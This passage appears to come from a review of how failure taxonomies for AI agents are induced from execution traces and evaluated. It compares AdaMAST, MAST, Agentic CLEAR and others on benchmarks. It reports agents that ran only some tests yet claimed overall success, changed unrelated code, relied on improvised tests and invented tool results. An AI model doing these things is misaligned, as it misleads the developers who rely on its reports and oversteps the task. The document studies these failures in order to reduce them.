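| Random guesses | 0.342 | 0.288 |
| Always the four most common categories | 0.459 | 0.199 |
| OSS-120B, full matches only | 0.377 | 0.261 |
| OSS-120B, full and partial matches | 0.427 | 0.374 |
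| GPT-5, full matches only | 0.467 | 0.368 |
| GPT-5, full and partial matches | 0.497 | 0.459 |

The best setting scores only 0.038 higher in micro-F1 than a program that never reads a trace, and OSS-120B scores lower than that program. GPT-5's issues score much higher than the program in macro-F1. The program that guesses four categories gets zero on the other eight, so its macro-F1 of 0.199 means it averages about 0.60 on the four it guesses. GPT-5's issues also identify some of the rarer kinds of error, which a developer is less likely to know about already.

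Even so, 0.459 is a modest score. An F1 of 0.459 for a single category could mean that the method finds 46% of the traces with that error and is right 46% of the time when it reports one.

### What the matching to categories hides

One issue can count towards several categories. GPT-5's issue about repeated tool misuse fully matches "tool selection errors" and partially matches three other categories, so every trace with that issue gets four labels. Two of the twelve categories, invented tool results and poor handling of context, have only partial matches in GPT-5's list. The list therefore automatically scores zero on both when only full matches count. This explains part of the rise in macro-F1 from 0.368 to 0.459 when partial matches count too.

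The comparison doesn't reward detail. One of GPT-5's issues is a failure to check how data were adjusted or measured, such as whether a price was intraday or closing. This counts as a misinterpretation of tool output. A vague issue such as "misreads results" would too, and could get the same score, though it would be much less useful to a developer.

A method can also get credit by coincidence, because the test compares labels for each trace as a whole. If the experts marked a formatting error in the third step and the judge flagged the format of the final answer, the method's label still counts as correct.

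A valid criticism can also lower a list's score. GPT-5's list includes a lack of cross-checking between independent sources, which the mapping treats as poor information retrieval. But an agent could easily find a good page and not check it against another, in which case the experts might have used a different category or marked nothing.

### AdaMAST on the same traces

Cemri and colleagues used the 117 traces to test whether AdaMAST's issue list helps models label traces as experts would. Four models labelled the traces with both TRAIL's own 20 categories and the 29 issues that AdaMAST had induced from the traces. The researchers reduced all the labels to three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system execution) and compared the models' labels with the experts'. Agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's issues.

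This result is surprising because the experts had used TRAIL's categories themselves. Perhaps "confuses two entities" is easier to recognise in a trace than "incorrect problem identification". Issues written by a language model may also suit other language models.

The lead may depend on how the models' answers were combined. In this comparison, a label counted if any of the four models chose it. Kappa for AdaMAST's issues fell to 0.500 when two models had to choose the label, and to 0.307 when three had to. When the models also had to quote evidence and then discuss their answers, kappa rose to the 0.725 mentioned earlier for two models and to 0.645 for three.

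On TRAIL's 20 narrow categories, each model's kappa with the experts was only 0.30 to 0.33 after the discussion, but pairs of models agreed with each other at 0.59 to 0.79. Some of the agreement between models must come from having just discussed the cases. A developer who saw only that agreement would still badly overestimate how well the models matched the experts.

These tests can't show whether AdaMAST or Agentic CLEAR makes the better list. In AdaMAST's test, models are given the list and read every trace, and the scoring covers three broad areas, while Agentic CLEAR's test relies on matched critiques and scores twelve categories.

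### People judging the issues directly

A simpler test is to show people a failure and an issue and ask whether they match. In ProbeAgent's test, described earlier, two annotators accepted an average of 90.0% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the similar but incorrect ones. They saw each pair separately, with excerpts from the trace, and had to give a reason.

An acceptance rate of 90% is a good result, but with only 30 failures its 95% interval is roughly 74% to 97%. Huang and colleagues drew the sample from failures that their method had already assigned to a group, so the test excludes failures that fitted no description. It also doesn't test whether a list of more than 500 descriptions is practical to use.

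Pitre and colleagues ran a larger check, on the 200 failed debates that annotators had first described without seeing the list. As well as the 93.4% of errors that fitted a specific issue, 98.1% fitted one of the six broad headings. Three annotators then labelled each debate with the list in view, and the researchers settled their disagreements and compared the result with the automatic labels:

| Comparison | Broad headings | Specific issues |
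|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other (Jaccard index) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Automatic labels with the settled labels (micro-F1) | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When both are measured by F1, the automatic labels match people about as well as people match each other. The two rows can't be compared directly because the annotators' agreement is a Jaccard index and the automatic labels' score is an F1. For a single pair of label sets, a Jaccard index of J corresponds to an F1 of 2J / (1 + J). Converted this way, the annotators' agreement is about 0.90 for headings and 0.84 for specific issues.

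The score for headings also needs a baseline like the one in the TRAIL test. Recovery failures appear in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. If those rates are right, a program that assigned both headings to every debate without reading it would have an F1 of 0.97 on recovery and 0.91 on consensus. The 0.84 for specific issues is more convincing because most of those issues are much less common.

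The same model can also give different answers when it labels the same material twice. In separate work on 304 debates, Pitre and colleagues had a model label premature consensus twice, with nearly identical definitions. The two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62). A small change in an issue's measured frequency may therefore come from relabelling the runs.

### What users thought of CLEAR

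Yehudai and colleagues asked twelve practitioners and researchers to try the original CLEAR, which analyses single responses, on three datasets. The participants rated it on a questionnaire, apparently out of 5:

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Usefulness, including finding issues they would have missed | 4.33 |
| Saving time | 4.25 |
| Better than their current practice | 4.25 |
| Identifying common failures at scale | 4.16 |
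| Trust in the results | 3.83 |

About three quarters of participants said they would act on the output or consider doing so. Trust had the lowest rating. Some participants found the issues vague, and some couldn't tell which errors mattered most. Participants also asked for clearer categories, automatic summaries and better highlighting of the relevant parts of each critique.

Those complaints are more informative than the ratings. The twelve participants were trying a new tool on somebody else's data, so they could say whether it looked useful, but a wrong issue didn't affect them. A stronger test would give two groups of developers the same failing agent, show only one group the issue list, and compare how many faults each group repaired in a day.

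### Redesigning agents with an issue list

Cemri and colleagues tested whether an AdaMAST list helps a program improve an agent, a test that does not rely on anyone's opinion. They used AdaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites an agent system and keeps promising versions. In the ordinary setup, a language model comments freely on what went wrong. In the AdaMAST setup, AdaEvolve receives the issues found in the failed runs, with quotations.

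| Benchmark | Test problems | Searches per method | Before the search | Free-text comments | AdaMAST issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 1 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 655 | 1 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 2 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (university maths) | 30 | 4 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
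| DROP (reasoning about text) | 30 | 5 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

The AdaMAST version did better on all five benchmarks, and it was never worse on average when the researchers repeated four of them with a Gemini model. The consistency is encouraging, but most of the gains are small. On TheoremQA, it led by a single problem in three of the four searches.

On OlympiadBench, which has the most test problems, the lead is about 26 problems. A third search, guided by the fixed MAST list, reached 89.5%, so the induced list was ahead of MAST by about 16 problems. But each figure comes from one search, and another search might have found a better or worse design. The search with free-text comments also ended after 26 rounds, while the one with AdaMAST ran for 97. The extra rounds can't explain the whole difference, because the AdaMAST search had already solved 8 of the 20 practice problems by round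 10, and the free-text search never solved more than 6.

It's less clear that the gain comes from having a list. On TheoremQA, Cemri and colleagues presented the same diagnoses in three formats: named issues, a prose summary and raw excerpts from the traces. Average scores over three searches were 56.7% with the named issues, 61.1% with the summary and 56.7% with the excerpts, which are too close to tell apart. They conclude that the gain doesn't come from the named format, and that a list is useful because many procedures can reuse it.

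The content of the list may matter a little more. On MMLU-Pro, the average score was 37.8% with a list made for that benchmark, 35.6% with one about university maths, and 33.3% with one about competitive programming. With 40 problems, the second and third lists were behind the first by about one problem and two problems, respectively.

### Checking an agent's work as it runs

An agent can also use the list to review its own work before it finishes. In the SWE-agent experiment mentioned at the start, the agent solved 35 of 50 tasks with AdaMAST's list and 34 with MAST's, so the two-percentage-point lead is a difference of one task.

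Cemri and colleagues repeated the comparison in Claude Code, a coding agent that already tests its own changes, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Over three rounds of 50 tasks, the agent solved 96 of 150 without a list, 101 with MAST and 106 with AdaMAST. The agent without a list also had no extra pauses for review, so only the comparison between MAST and AdaMAST isolates the effect of the list's contents.

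The paper suggests that AdaMAST made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time. The evidence is slight. The agent solved 28 tasks in all three rounds with AdaMAST, compared with 27 without a list.

If the list works as intended, the failures on it should become less common. For one of the three rounds, a judge looked for AdaMAST's issues in all the finished work, after the researchers had removed any sign of which list the agent had used:

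| | No list | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran only some tests and reported overall success | 21 | 17 | 23 |
| Changed unrelated parts of the program | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| All issues found | 51 | 36 | 48 |
| Tasks solved, out of 50 | 30 | 34 | 35 |

The agent with AdaMAST committed the most common failure about as often as the agent without a list, even though its instructions described that failure. MAST reduced the total much more, but led to one fewer solved task. In SWE-agent, AdaMAST did seem to eliminate one failure, as patches containing material that didn't belong there fell from 13 cases to none. Reliance on improvised tests instead of the proper ones barely changed, from 12 cases to 14. Naming a failure may be more likely to prevent it when the agent can easily see it in its own work than when avoiding it takes more effort.

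The researchers also tried the method on 133 questions about office documents. This time, the agent without the list had the same pauses for review as the agent with it. The agent with the list answered 69 questions correctly, and the agent without it answered 59. Twenty questions were answered correctly only with the list and ten only without it, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. The lead nearly disappeared when answers within 5% of the correct figure were counted as right.

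Pitre and colleagues tested their issues differently, by building a program that warns of a failure one round before it starts. For one failure, in which the agents don't recover after one of them answers "unknown", the program was right in 89% of debates, while never warning would have been right in 69%. A simpler rule, to warn whenever an agent says that it doesn't know, did about as well on precision and recall combined. For premature consensus, accuracy rose from 56% to 66%. These tests don't show whether acting on a warning would prevent the failure.

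### Choosing among several attempts

A list can also help to pick the best of several attempts at a task. Cemri and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts from each of three agents:

| Method | Terminus 2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 61.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% |
| Model that checks attempts without a failure list | 71.2% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
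| Selection with MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Selection with AdaMAST | 73.0% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Always picking a successful attempt if there is one | 77.5% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

Selection clearly helps. AdaMAST's lead over MAST is about four tasks for Terminus 2, three for Claude Code and one for ForgeCode.

However, the results don't seem to depend much on whether the issues fit the tasks. When the researchers replaced the list with one made for olympiad problems, selection reached 74.2% for Terminus 2 and 72.4% for Claude Code, as good as or better than with the list made for these tasks. The selection program can ignore issues that don't help and rely on general signs of trouble instead, so Cemri and colleagues treat this test as weaker evidence for the content of the list than the searches and the checks during a run.

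### Why a long checklist can mislead

In a further experiment, Cemri and colleagues gave a language model a list of issues and a run it hadn't seen, and asked whether the run had succeeded. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones. These are the results for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with a list induced from 40 runs:

| Benchmark and model | No list | With the list |
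|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA, 27 billion parameters | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| TheoremQA, 122 billion parameters | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| Terminal-Bench, 27 billion parameters | 0.840 | 0.820 |
| Terminal-Bench, 122 billion parameters | 0.800 | 0.790 |

The list made almost no difference. But giving the model the list worked better than giving it all 40 traces on TheoremQA, and only slightly worse on Terminal-Bench. The list also used far less text. On Terminal-Bench, it added about 1,200 tokens, while the traces added about 114,000.

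The researchers then required the model to go through the list issue by issue and cite evidence before deciding. On TheoremQA, balanced accuracy fell by between 0.13 and 0.24. The model found real flaws in successful runs and concluded that those runs had failed. It still tended to rank successful runs above failed ones, so this check mainly made it predict failure too often.

This fits Pitre and colleagues' finding that 91.2% of successful debates contained at least one error. A judge that checks for 30 possible issues will nearly always find something. These issues may be worth recording, but the judge should decide separately whether the run succeeded, preferably from a test of the result.

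### Keeping a list current in production

All of these tests use a fixed collection of runs, but in a system in daily use, old failures stop and new ones appear as the developer changes prompts and tools.

AdaMAST can revise a list by checking it against recent traces, then merging, adding or relabelling issues. During the long search on OlympiadBench, the list shrank from 36 issues to 16. Midway through the search it had 28 issues, and 12 of those had stopped appearing by round 92.

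An issue that has stopped appearing hasn't necessarily been fixed. Suppose outdated sources affected 35% of reports before a repair, and the next ten reports have none. Without a working repair, that would happen only about 1% of the time, so the developer can reasonably close the issue. If invented sources affected 1% of reports, the developer would need about 300 clean reports to reach the 95% confidence level used earlier, or 1,500 if the judge catches only a fifth of the cases.

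The developer should also keep the description of a closed issue and continue to check new runs against it. If the list is rebuilt from scratch each week, a failure that returns may get a different name and look new. With the old record, the developer can reopen the issue, see which repair was tried and look for what has changed since.
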